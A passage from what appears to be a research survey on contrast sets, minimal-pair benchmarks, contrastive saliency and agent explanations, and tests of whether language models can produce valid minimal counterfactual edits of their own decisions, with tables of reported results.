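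CondaQA, a newer example, asks the same question about an original passage containing a negation and three edited versions of it. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports that the older model BERT-large gets 46.8 per cent of the answers right but gets all four right in only 2.2 per cent of groups. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right in 4.8 per cent of groups.

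### How newer models do

The 2020 scores are out of date, but some later models still have not closed the gap. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested two language models on CondaQA and on Gardner and colleagues' DROP contrast sets. The table compares these models with people and with MTMSN, the system tested on DROP in 2020.

| | DROP, originals (F1) | DROP, consistency | CondaQA, originals | CondaQA, consistency |
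|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTMSN | 79.9 | 39.0 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.9 | 35.5 | 78.8 | 48.5 |
| o3-mini | 84.3 | 53.5 | 72.4 | 45.9 |
| People | 96.4 | – | 91.9 | 81.6 |

The comparison with MTMSN is rough because MTMSN was trained on DROP's training questions. The two language models are also old, so current ones may well do better.

Models have little room to improve on some contrast sets. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish using misogynistic language from mentioning or condemning it, in text that mixes Hindi and English. The best conventional classifier had 92.8 per cent accuracy and 81.9 per cent consistency, while a frontier language model scored 100 per cent on both. The paper calls the perfect score an "optimistic author-model ceiling", so it is weak evidence of how a model would do on a set it did not help create. However, *Revisiting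 the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested 46 models on sets of slightly different instructions and found that they frequently failed to follow every instruction in a set.

Tests built from minimal pairs of sentences are also split between solved and unsolved. BLiMP, which Yin and Neubig used to check saliency maps, is nearly solved. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to choose the better sentence in 348 of its pairs. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on 94 to 95 per cent of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did.

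Irish was much harder for language models in 2025. In *Irish-BLiMP*, McGiff, Tran and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent and fluent speakers scored 90.1 per cent on 1,020 handwritten pairs. The researchers had minimised or disabled GPT-5's reasoning, so its score may understate its ability.

Minimal pairs can also have gaps. On *BLiMPPI* (2026), which covers polarity items such as "ever", a simple model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 63.2 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian benchmark, notes that correcting for sentence length and word frequency can change the results of such tests.

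### When language models write or check the sets

Writing and checking examples by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models for both, which seems to make the tests easier. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and edits for DROP and CondaQA. NLP researchers often thought the generated versions followed the instructions better than the human ones, but the generated versions were mostly easier for models. On DROP edits that add a reasoning step, o3-mini's consistency was 60 per cent on the human version and 76 per cent on the generated one. Llama 3.3 was an exception on CondaQA, where its consistency fell from 51 to 36 per cent.

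Tang and Qu checked existing sentence pairs in English and Quebec French by having Gemini rate the sentences, and flagged each pair in which it didn't rate the intended sentence higher. Among pairs whose labels most human judges supported, ten open models scored 18.9 points lower on the flagged pairs than on the others. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. In the French data, only 85 of the 426 removed pairs had labels that the judges didn't support.

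This bias is the opposite of the one Gardner and colleagues wanted to avoid, because the filter removes pairs that people get right and models get wrong.

### Four possible outcomes of an edit

An edit to an example the model got right can change the gold label, the model's output, both or neither.

| | Output changes | Output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label changes | Correct sensitivity | Missed change |
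| Gold label stays the same | Adversarial flip | Correct stability |

When a task has more than two labels, a model's output can change to the wrong label, so correct sensitivity requires the new output to match the new gold label.

Most edits in a contrast set belong in the top row. Gardner and colleagues point out that adversarial examples are almost the reverse, and these belong in the bottom left.

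A contrastive edit, such as those MiCE finds, changes the model's prediction, but it may or may not change the gold label. If the gold label changes too, the model is correctly sensitive to the edit, as when a film review's praise is rewritten as complaints. If the gold label stays the same, the edit is an adversarial flip, and MiCE's change from "7/10" to "4/10" is arguably an example. Both kinds of edit count as successes in the flip rate.

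A method that reports only successful flips also can't reveal missed changes. It could produce a small, fluent edit for every sentence without showing that the parser usually ignores the words after "with". A set made up entirely of label-changing edits can't contain an adversarial flip.

### What a wrong answer rules out

A model that always followed the task's rule would get every correctly labelled example right, so a single wrong answer shows that the model does not always follow it. Many wrong answers can also refute weaker claims. For example, the parsing results are strong evidence against the claim that the parser usually takes the whole phrase into account.

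Even this depends on the gold label being right. In 19 of the 348 BLiMP pairs that Tang and Qu used, at most half of the human judges chose the sentence that BLiMP labels acceptable. The judges were evenly divided between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", so a model that prefers the second hasn't clearly made a mistake.

A perfect score doesn't confirm that the model follows the rule, because experts write only a few of the many possible variations. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Consistency is at best an upper limit on how well a model handles the possible variations of an example. The 78 per cent consistency on IMDb was high for 2020, but further edits to the same reviews could have lowered it but not raised it.

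A contrast set also doesn't identify the rule the model follows. To make one negative IMDb review positive, the expert changed a "promising" premise to a "perfect" one, "copious" gags to "hilarious" ones, and a film that "fails miserably" to connect with its audience to one that creates a deep connection. A model that only detects "fails", one that counts favourable adjectives, and one that bases its label on the review's overall meaning could all label both versions correctly. The set therefore doesn't show which of these changes mattered to the model's choice of negative rather than positive for the original.

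### Edits that separate two rules

A contrast set can identify a rule only if its edits distinguish that rule from others the model might be following. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) does this for the meaning of grammatical patterns. One item begins "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt" and has two continuations, one naming Gianna as the person who provided the receipt and the other naming Nancy. The model should give the correct continuation a higher probability. In another version, the continuations name the person who received the receipt, and both versions also appear with the names swapped.

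The table shows how three simple rules would do on the four versions.

| Sentence and question | Correct answer | Choose the first name | Choose the last name | Always choose Gianna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gianna left Nancy...; who provided it? | Gianna | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Gianna left Nancy...; who received it? | Nancy | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Nancy left Gianna...; who provided it? | Nancy | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
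| Nancy left Gianna...; who received it? | Gianna | Wrong | Right | Right |

All three rules have an accuracy of 50 per cent and a consistency of zero, but we can distinguish them by which answers they get right and wrong. This pattern can't exclude every other rule, though anyone who suspects another one can write a version on which that rule would give a different answer.

Oba and Sugawara measured the gaps between these versions while two OLMo 2 models were training. The gaps were small at first, when the models were close to guessing, then grew as the models apparently picked up shallow rules, and shrank again as their answers improved. Among finished models, GPT-5 interpreted most of the nine patterns correctly, while open models with 70 billion parameters still failed on some. When made-up words replaced the content words, Llama 3.1 70B's scores fell to slightly above chance on the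 four patterns tested. Familiar words had evidently helped it a lot, although made-up words may also make the test harder for other reasons.

Labelling each edit by type gives similar evidence in an ordinary contrast set. On DROP, MTMSN scored 67.5 F1 when the edit added a reasoning step but only 47.3 when it changed the order of events. MTMSN could have assumed that questions follow the order of the passage, or it could have had a more general problem with dates.

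### Edits that should make no difference

A model might fail on an edited text because it can't handle the new meaning, or because any rewriting disrupts its predictions. To tell which, we need control edits that don't change the gold label. CondaQA includes such edits. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) explains that CondaQA's paraphrase edits keep the meaning of the negated sentence, while its scope edits change what is negated.

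For example, in one passage a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile". The scope edit adds the guitar to the things destroyed, which changes the answer to "Could he still use the guitar?" from yes to no.

Gill and colleagues report that o3-mini answered 72.4 per cent of the original questions correctly. It got both the original and the paraphrase right 69.6 per cent of the time, so rewording alone seems to have had little effect. It got both the original and the scope edit right only 55.5 per cent of the time. People also found the scope edits somewhat harder, getting both questions right 93.6 per cent of the time with the paraphrase and 86.5 per cent with the scope edit.

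The paraphrase score means little by itself, however, because a model that ignored the passage and always gave the same answer would pass every paraphrase. It would fail whenever the scope edit changed the correct answer. A model that changed its answer after every edit could do well on edits that change the label but would fail on the paraphrases. A test needs both kinds of edit to rule out both strategies.

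The proportion of changes that alter the right decision matters too. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026) made pairs of tool-choice tasks for AI agents without selecting for pairs in which the right decision changed. The right decision stayed the same in 346 of the 408 usable pairs. A test containing only changes that alter the right decision would not show how a model handles the more common kind, which leave it the same.

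### From single edits to average effects

Two earlier datasets illustrate the difference between editing a text to change its label and editing it to change one feature. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had people rewrite film reviews and inference examples to fit a different label, changing no more than necessary. They then added the rewritten texts and their new labels to the training data.

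Adding edited reviews to the training data might weaken a shortcut. Suppose 100 training reviews mention a certain actor and 70 of them are positive, so the name is a useful clue. If editors reverse the sentiment of all 100 but leave the name in place, 70 of the new reviews are negative and 30 are positive. The combined data then have 100 positive and 100 negative reviews that mention the actor, so the name alone no longer predicts the label.

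The edits can also introduce shortcuts. If editors often add "terrible" to make a review negative, that word becomes an even stronger clue to the label. For a similar reason, Gardner and colleagues advise against training on examples collected in the same way as a contrast set. Tan and Blanco found that older models trained on the training portions of two negation benchmarks scored above 99 per cent on several of the benchmarks' tests, which left almost no differences between models to measure.

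Kaushik and colleagues' edits are also a poor guide to which feature a model uses, because an editor may change anything that helps reverse the label. The restaurant reviews in CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced in 2022, are better suited to this because people edited them to change one named feature (food, service, ambiance or noise). A careful editor changes the service and keeps everything else the same. Comparing existing reviews with good and bad service would be less informative, because a customer who complains about the waiter may also complain about the food.

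The average effect of service on a model f is then

(1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ with bad service) − f(xᵢ with good service)],

where f gives the probability of "positive" and n is the number of pairs. With two labels, this is the average of Jacovi and colleagues' δ with the sign reversed, except that a person has rewritten the concept where they erased it. The numbers below are invented, and the last column comes from rewording each review without changing its meaning.

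| Review | Good service | Bad service | Change | Change after rewording only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.65 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| Average | | | −0.30 | −0.02 |

On average, bad service lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.30, of which rewording accounts for about 0.02. Counting flips would suggest that service seldom matters, because only review C changes label. Measuring the change in probability doesn't require the gold label to change, which is useful here because a review that praises the food may still be positive overall after the service gets worse.

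An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If bad service lowered the probability by 0.3 in half the reviews and raised it by 0.3 in the other half, the average change would be zero even though the probability changed in every review. The individual changes would show this, and comparing the two groups of reviews might suggest why the direction differs.

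## Do contrastive explanations help people understand a model?

Contrastive explanation began as an account of how people explain events, but most tests of the methods involve only models. Tests with people usually measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output when given the explanation.

### Guessing GPT-2's next word

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* reports a user study with ten graduate students in machine learning. The students saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, such as "herself" and "himself". They guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred, then said whether the explanation had helped. Ten of the 20 word pairs came from BLiMP, and the other ten were words that GPT-2 often confuses, such as "son" and "brother". Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, for a total of 4,000 judgements. GPT-2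 had preferred the wrong next word in half of the sentences, so a student who always chose the correct next word would score 50 per cent.

For each word pair, a student got either no explanation or one of four kinds of saliency map. All figures are percentages.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Accuracy when GPT-2 was right | Accuracy when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations called useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
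| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Contrast raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with either method, or 12 to 13 more correct guesses in 800. If the judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Yin and Neubig's mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between students and between word pairs, gave a p-value of 0.050, the usual threshold for significance.

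The students did no better than guessing when GPT-2 was wrong, whichever explanation they had. This is a serious weakness, because people most need to anticipate a model's mistakes. In the raw percentages, contrastive explanations seem to help mainly when GPT-2 was wrong. But the mixed-effects model estimates a gain of 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right and a loss of 1 point when it was wrong, so it's unclear where the small overall gain comes from.

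Students found contrastive erasure maps more useful than ordinary ones, though contrast barely changed the students' accuracy. They called 46.5 per cent of the ordinary maps useful and 64.9 per cent of the contrastive ones. With gradient × input, the difference in usefulness was under two percentage points. The large gain for erasure therefore reflects how unhelpful students found the ordinary maps as much as any general advantage of contrast.

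Students were right more often when they called the map useful. With contrastive erasure, they were right 70.5 per cent of the time when they called it useful and 53.7 per cent when they didn't. With ordinary erasure, the figures were 65.9 and 60.8 per cent. Contrast may have made it easier to recognise which maps to rely on, although students may also have called a map useful because the sentence was easy.

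The study can't show that the students learned how GPT-2 works in general, because each map explained the prediction they had to guess. If a map shows that "teenagers" raised the score of the chosen word, a student can infer that the word was "themselves". In a harder test, students would see explanations for some sentences and predict the model's choices for others.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a test closer to this. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's written explanation of its original answer and then with it. These explanations weren't contrastive, but the results had the same pattern. With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

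Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but they could also mislead. One participant read that delivering mail is less dangerous than some other jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth classify this as a case where a plausible detail doesn't determine the model's next answer.

They also used language models in place of the human participants. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 points for a stronger one, averaged over three models being explained. People gained two points in the study of GPT-4, so simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones.

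### Do people mark different words when given a foil?

In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption behind this approach, that contrastive explanations are closer to how people explain decisions. They collected human rationales, the words people mark as evidence for a label, for 100 short biographies of psychologists, nurses, physicians, surgeons and dentists. One group of annotators answered questions such as "why is this person described as a surgeon?", and another answered questions such as "why a surgeon rather than a physician?". Three people marked each biography in each condition.

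The annotators marked about eight words per biography for the ordinary question and four for the contrastive one. In a surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only for the ordinary question. Lipton's Difference Condition also excludes it from the contrastive explanation, since a physician has a medical degree too.

Eberle and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the two conditions ranged from 0.4 for physicians to 0.73 for dentists, similar to the agreement among annotators who had answered the same question. Dentists' and surgeons' biographies usually contain obvious words such as "dental" and "surgery", but physicians' biographies often have no such word.

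The foil may still have made a difference, because kappa can fall in the reported range even when the foil removes half of the evidence. Suppose one group marks eight words in a 60-word biography and the other marks only four of those eight. They agree on 93 per cent of the words, while chance would produce about 82 per cent agreement, so kappa is (0.933 − 0.818) / (1 − 0.818), or 0.63.

The instructions may explain some of the reduction. Both groups had to mark all the relevant words, but only the contrastive group had to leave out words that supported the other occupation. A trial round had also removed people with low agreement from the contrastive group, which may have made its rationales more consistent.

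Eberle and colleagues compared models' ordinary and contrastive saliency maps on four datasets: two for sentiment, one of medical biographies and one of encyclopedia articles about animals. They used RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 in three sizes each, and three methods: gradient norm, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation. On the sentiment datasets, using RoBERTa with relevance propagation, the two kinds of map marked almost exactly the same words, with a kappa of 0.99 on film reviews. This is unsurprising because, with only two labels, evidence for one is normally evidence against the other.

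The table gives the rank correlation between ordinary and contrastive maps on the other two datasets, for the small, base and large versions of each model.

| Model | Medical biographies, 5 labels | Animal articles, 8 labels |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.90, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.76, 0.74, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38, 0.48, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.79, 0.54 |

The ordinary and contrastive maps were nearly interchangeable for RoBERTa but clearly different for T5. Even when two maps are highly correlated, their most important words can differ. In one nurse's biography, the top word was "worked" in RoBERTa's ordinary map and "abortion" in its contrastive map.

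Ordinary and contrastive maps also agreed about equally well with both sets of human rationales over all the medical biographies, and in most comparisons the agreement figures differed by at most 0.06. Eberle and colleagues reduced each map to its top-scoring words, keeping as many as the annotators had marked. This discards the words' scores, so it could hide some differences between the maps.

### Do the two studies conflict?

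The two studies measure different things, so their results can both be right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausibility, whether people find an explanation coherent and understandable, from utility, whether it helps them achieve a goal. Eberle and colleagues measured a form of plausibility, the overlap between the words that maps and people mark. Yin and Neubig measured utility for one goal, guessing GPT-2's output. Two maps can overlap heavily and still differ in the one word that reveals the answer. Sun's thesis also includes a study with people on another kind of utility, which examines how evidence and explanations help them check a model's verdict on a factual claim.

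The choice of foils matters too. As in the "barking" example, naming a closely competing word can change a map of GPT-2's next-word choice a lot. A classifier with five or eight labels has far fewer alternatives to distinguish. T5's results fit this account, because it writes its label as text instead of choosing from a fixed list, and its ordinary and contrastive maps differed most on the biographies. Eberle and colleagues likewise expect contrast to be most useful for models that generate text. They also found that RoBERTa's ordinary and contrastive maps were less alike when its top two labels had similar probabilities.

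The ordinary question may also have had an implied foil. Both groups of annotators read in the guidelines that everyone in the biographies had one of five medical occupations, so those asked "why a dentist?" knew the four alternatives. They may have inferred a foil from these, as Besch and Gerstenberg's participants did from what could have happened instead. The two sets of rationales would then be similar because both were contrastive. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively, but their data are also consistent with people supplying their own foils. A better test would hide the list of occupations from the group asked the ordinary question.

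Their evidence is stronger against the practical claim that naming a foil makes a classifier's highlights more like a person's, since it didn't do so on these datasets.

### Short answers to the wrong question

Saliency maps are hard to read and may be unfaithful, so if a contrastive map doesn't help people, the problem could be the map rather than the contrast. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) avoids much of this problem by studying belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose reasons are explicit. Such an agent follows a tree of goals and plans written by its designers, so software can read the reasons for an action directly from the tree.

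In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including the goal of getting kitchen coffee, a colleague's absence from her office and a preference for kitchen coffee over coffee from a shop. When asked why it didn't borrow a colleague's card, the agent gives only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The method removes the goals that the fact and foil share, along with the choices made before the two diverge. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full explanation had more than ten parts.

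Winikoff then tested the explanations on people and analysed 104 responses. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. They received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions for all six scenarios.

Participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The groups given explanations didn't differ significantly in how they rated the quality or level of detail. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with median scores of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Trust among people who got no explanation fell in between and didn't differ significantly from trust with either kind. In two scenarios, full explanations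 left people less confident that the system had acted correctly than no explanation did.

The evidence on understanding is weaker. Participants rated their understanding higher with contrastive explanations in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.041). Six independent tests would have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if there were no real difference. Participants didn't have to predict what the agent would do next, so the study doesn't measure simulatability. The higher trust was appropriate because the systems were trustworthy, but the study doesn't show whether contrastive explanations would raise trust in an agent that was making a mistake.

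The scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation suggest why contrastive ones can fail. In one, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the foil is tossing it. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula". This leaves out that the first side was cooked, so it wouldn't help someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. Winikoff suggests that participants hadn't thought of tossing as a likely alternative.

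The extended version of *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* gives the full wording of the explanations, which suggests the same problem in another scenario. A drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station. According to the contrastive explanation, it did this instead of charging because it wasn't at the station yet. The explanation doesn't mention the low battery. Readers would presumably be more likely to ask why the drone stopped guiding a rescuer, and the low battery is the reason. The explanation named charging as the foil, but most readers probably had a different one in mind.

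Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that predicted it instead. The system recommended exercises, used a second model to predict what an average person would have chosen, and explained the difference between its recommendation and the predicted choice. In an experiment with 628 people, this improved participants' own skill at the task more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. When participants chose first and their choice was used as the foil, they learned a similar amount but felt less competent and less autonomous.

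This is the clearest benefit of contrast in these studies, but participants learned about exercise, which they could do without understanding the system that gave the advice. The evidence that the foil has to match the person's thinking is also limited. Participants learned more with a predicted foil than with a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant. The predicted foil was the same for everyone, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting each person's choice separately might help more.

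## Can a language model say what would have changed its answer?

Winikoff's agents could give their reasons because designers had written them into a tree. A language model has no such tree, but it can write, so a user can ask it for an explanation. Suppose a model judges that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. If a doctor asks what would have changed its answer to "low risk", it might reply that a blood pressure of 110 would have. This reply is a self-generated counterfactual explanation. It is like one of MiCE's contrastive edits, except that the model being explained writes it, without a separate editor or a search.

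### Testing an edit in a fresh context

A reply like this is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, so anyone who can run the model can check it:

1. The model answers a question about an input.
2. The user names a foil and asks for an edited input that would have led the model to give it.
3. The user starts a new conversation and asks the original question about the edited input.

The edit is valid if the model now gives the foil. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) introduced this kind of check and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

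The new conversation matters because the old one shows the model which answer the edit was meant to produce. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* ran the last step with and without the earlier turns. On income predictions from census data, including them raised the share of Llama 3.3 70B's edits that were valid from 67 to 99 per cent. On hypothetical decisions, such as whether to grant someone a loan, including them lowered the share from 90 to 77 per cent.

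Some edits fail because of ordinary mistakes, such as arithmetic errors. In one example from the same paper, Llama 3.1 70B correctly solved a word problem about a parcel that starts at 2 pounds, triples in weight, gains 2 pounds and then doubles, for a total of 16. To make the answer 25, it changed the starting weight to 3 pounds, which gives 22; the correct starting weight was 3.5 pounds. In a fresh context, the model answered the edited problem with 26, so the edit also failed to change its own answer to 25.

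A single run is not conclusive evidence of whether an edit changes the model's answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so an edit that lands near the decision boundary may change the answer in one run but not in the next.

### Too far or not far enough

Validity alone is a weak test. Suppose a model judges loan applicants by a whole-number score from 0 to 100 and accepts those with 50 or more. An applicant with a score of 38 asks what would have changed the answer.

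| Proposed edit | Size of the change | Valid? | Excess over the smallest valid edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 42 | Yes | 30 |
| 42 | 4 | No | – |
| 50 | 12 | Yes | 0 |

Raising the score from 38 to 80 does reverse the rejection, but the applicant learns only that the model's decision changes somewhere between those scores. The edit to 42 looks more useful, but an applicant who raised the score to 42 would still be rejected.

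A model can produce either edit without information about where the boundary is. A model that always proposed 80 would have perfect validity for rejected applicants. A model that always added 4 would produce valid edits only for scores from 46 to 49, which is 8 per cent of the scores below 50. But those edits would land on 50 to 53, on average only 1.5 points further than necessary.

### Seven models with fully mapped boundaries

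Nobody can try every possible edit to a paragraph, so the smallest valid one is usually unknown. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using descriptions with only two to four features, each with a limited list of values. They built three datasets that contain every combination:

- **Income:** whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education (1,920 combinations).
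- **House prices:** whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600).
- **Heart disease:** whether a patient has it, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936).

The researchers recorded each model's answer to every combination, which gave them a complete map of its decision boundary. They could then look up the closest input that received the foil. The explanation concerns the model's own answer, so it doesn't matter whether the model was right about incomes or house prices.

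The distance between two inputs z and z′ with p features is

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ,

so adding one bedroom, on a scale from 1 to 5, to a house with four features is a change of ¼ × ¼, or 0.0625. The excess distance of a valid edit is its distance from the original minus that of the smallest valid edit.

Mayne and colleagues made two requests in separate conversations. In the plain request, they asked the model for a revised input that would have led to the other answer. In the minimal request, they asked for the smallest such revision, explained how to measure distance, and told the model that the revised input should fall just across its decision boundary. Each cell in the table gives the figures for income, house prices and heart disease, in that order.

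| Model | Plain request: validity (%) | Plain request: excess distance | Minimal request: validity (%) | Minimal request: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99, 100, 100 | 0.15, 0.32, 0.19 | 50, 15, 32 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100, 100, 100 | 0.14, 0.41, 0.30 | 15, 10, 25 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89, 92, 94 | 0.11, 0.35, 0.41 | 11, 13, 34 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 |
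| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93, 78, 91 | 0.06, 0.30, 0.30 | 10, 21, 25 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100, 100, 100 | 0.11, 0.37, 0.47 | 67, 18, 23 | 0.02, 0.07, 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99, 100, 100 | 0.15, 0.38, 0.34 | 52, 19, 19 | 0.03, 0.05, 0.01 |
| o3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 50, 40, 32 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

With the plain request, the edits nearly always changed the answer as intended, but they were much larger than necessary. To get a price above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46 per cent of cases. We learn little from this except that o3 expects big houses to be expensive.

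When the models were asked for the smallest edit that would change their answer, most of their edits were too small to change it. Average validity, the share of edits that changed the answer, fell to 36 per cent on income, 20 per cent on house prices and 27 per cent on heart disease. The models found a smallest valid edit 14.9 per cent of the time, up from 2.9 per cent when they were asked only for an edit that would change the answer.

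The low excess distances in the last column are weak evidence of good performance, because they cover only the valid edits. A small edit is valid only if the original input was already close to the boundary, as with the model that always adds 4.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Within this group, though, the more capable models had no clear advantage, and neither did the three reasoning models (o3 and the two DeepSeek models), which write out long reasoning before they answer.

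### Why the edits fail

The failures could come from an unclear prompt. The model might also be able to predict its own answers but not do so, or it might predict them wrongly because it has no access to its own decision boundary. Mayne and colleagues tested these possibilities, and also whether the model's answers are too unstable to have a definite boundary and whether the model is unable to calculate the distances.

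| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request | 20 rewordings of each request (Llama 3.3 70B, house prices) | None produced edits that were both valid and minimal |
| Unstable answers | 50 rewordings of the income question (Llama 3.3 70B) | 91.4% of the failed edits failed under all 50 |
| Trouble with distances | Pick the closest of four houses to a given one | Reasoning models 99–100% correct, the others 58–72% |
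| No attempt at self-prediction | Instructions to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits (DeepSeek-R1 70B, house prices) | Validity rose from 21.4% to 23.3% |

Wording and instability don't seem to explain the failures well, at least for Llama. Trouble with distances may hold back the weaker models, but at least half of o3's minimal edits failed even though it chose the closest house every time.

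The other two readings are harder to separate. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It often wrote about the boundary of some other model that it couldn't inspect. When told to predict its own answer, it did, but its predictions were often wrong and its edits hardly improved. So the lack of self-simulation doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, which favours the reading that the model lacks access to its boundary. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one model on one dataset and they didn't measure how accurate the self-predictions were.

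One suggested reason for the lack of access is that standard training rewards a model for predicting text and solving problems, but never for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation.

A user who can run the model can find its boundary by testing inputs instead of asking the model for it. In the loan example, repeatedly halving the interval between 38 and 100 would find the switch at 50 in at most six runs.

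### Edits to ordinary text

Model size seems to matter more with ordinary text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and natural language inference. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

A model's success at editing a text to change its own answer is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it sounds, because a model that knows how people write bad reviews can turn a good review into one that almost any sentiment classifier, including the model itself, would call negative. The edits mostly stayed close to the original texts, but nobody knows how small an edit would have been enough to change the answer.

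In one variation, Kalyvas and colleagues had the model identify the evidence for its answer and then edit that evidence. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as evidence, but they changed the label less often. The extra step made the explanations look better to human readers but describe the model less accurately.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

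Models more often explain their answers in ordinary sentences, without proposing an edit. A reader can still use these explanations to predict the model's other answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. The reader will expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

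*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) evaluates explanations with a measure called counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, then infers what the model would output for a different input, or decides that the explanation isn't enough to tell. A good explanation is general, meaning it applies to inputs the reader hasn't seen, and precise, meaning the reader's inferences match what the model does. When the output is a whole text, readers can predict only some of its features. For example, they might infer that a news summary will mention an opening ceremony, but not the wording.

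Many predictions are easy without an explanation, so a fair test has to subtract those. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the normalised simulatability gain,

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement.

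In one study, 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, classified cases, for example by whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. The explanations improved these predictions for all 18 models, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. More reasoning made little difference, and the larger proprietary models had no clear advantage over the smaller ones.

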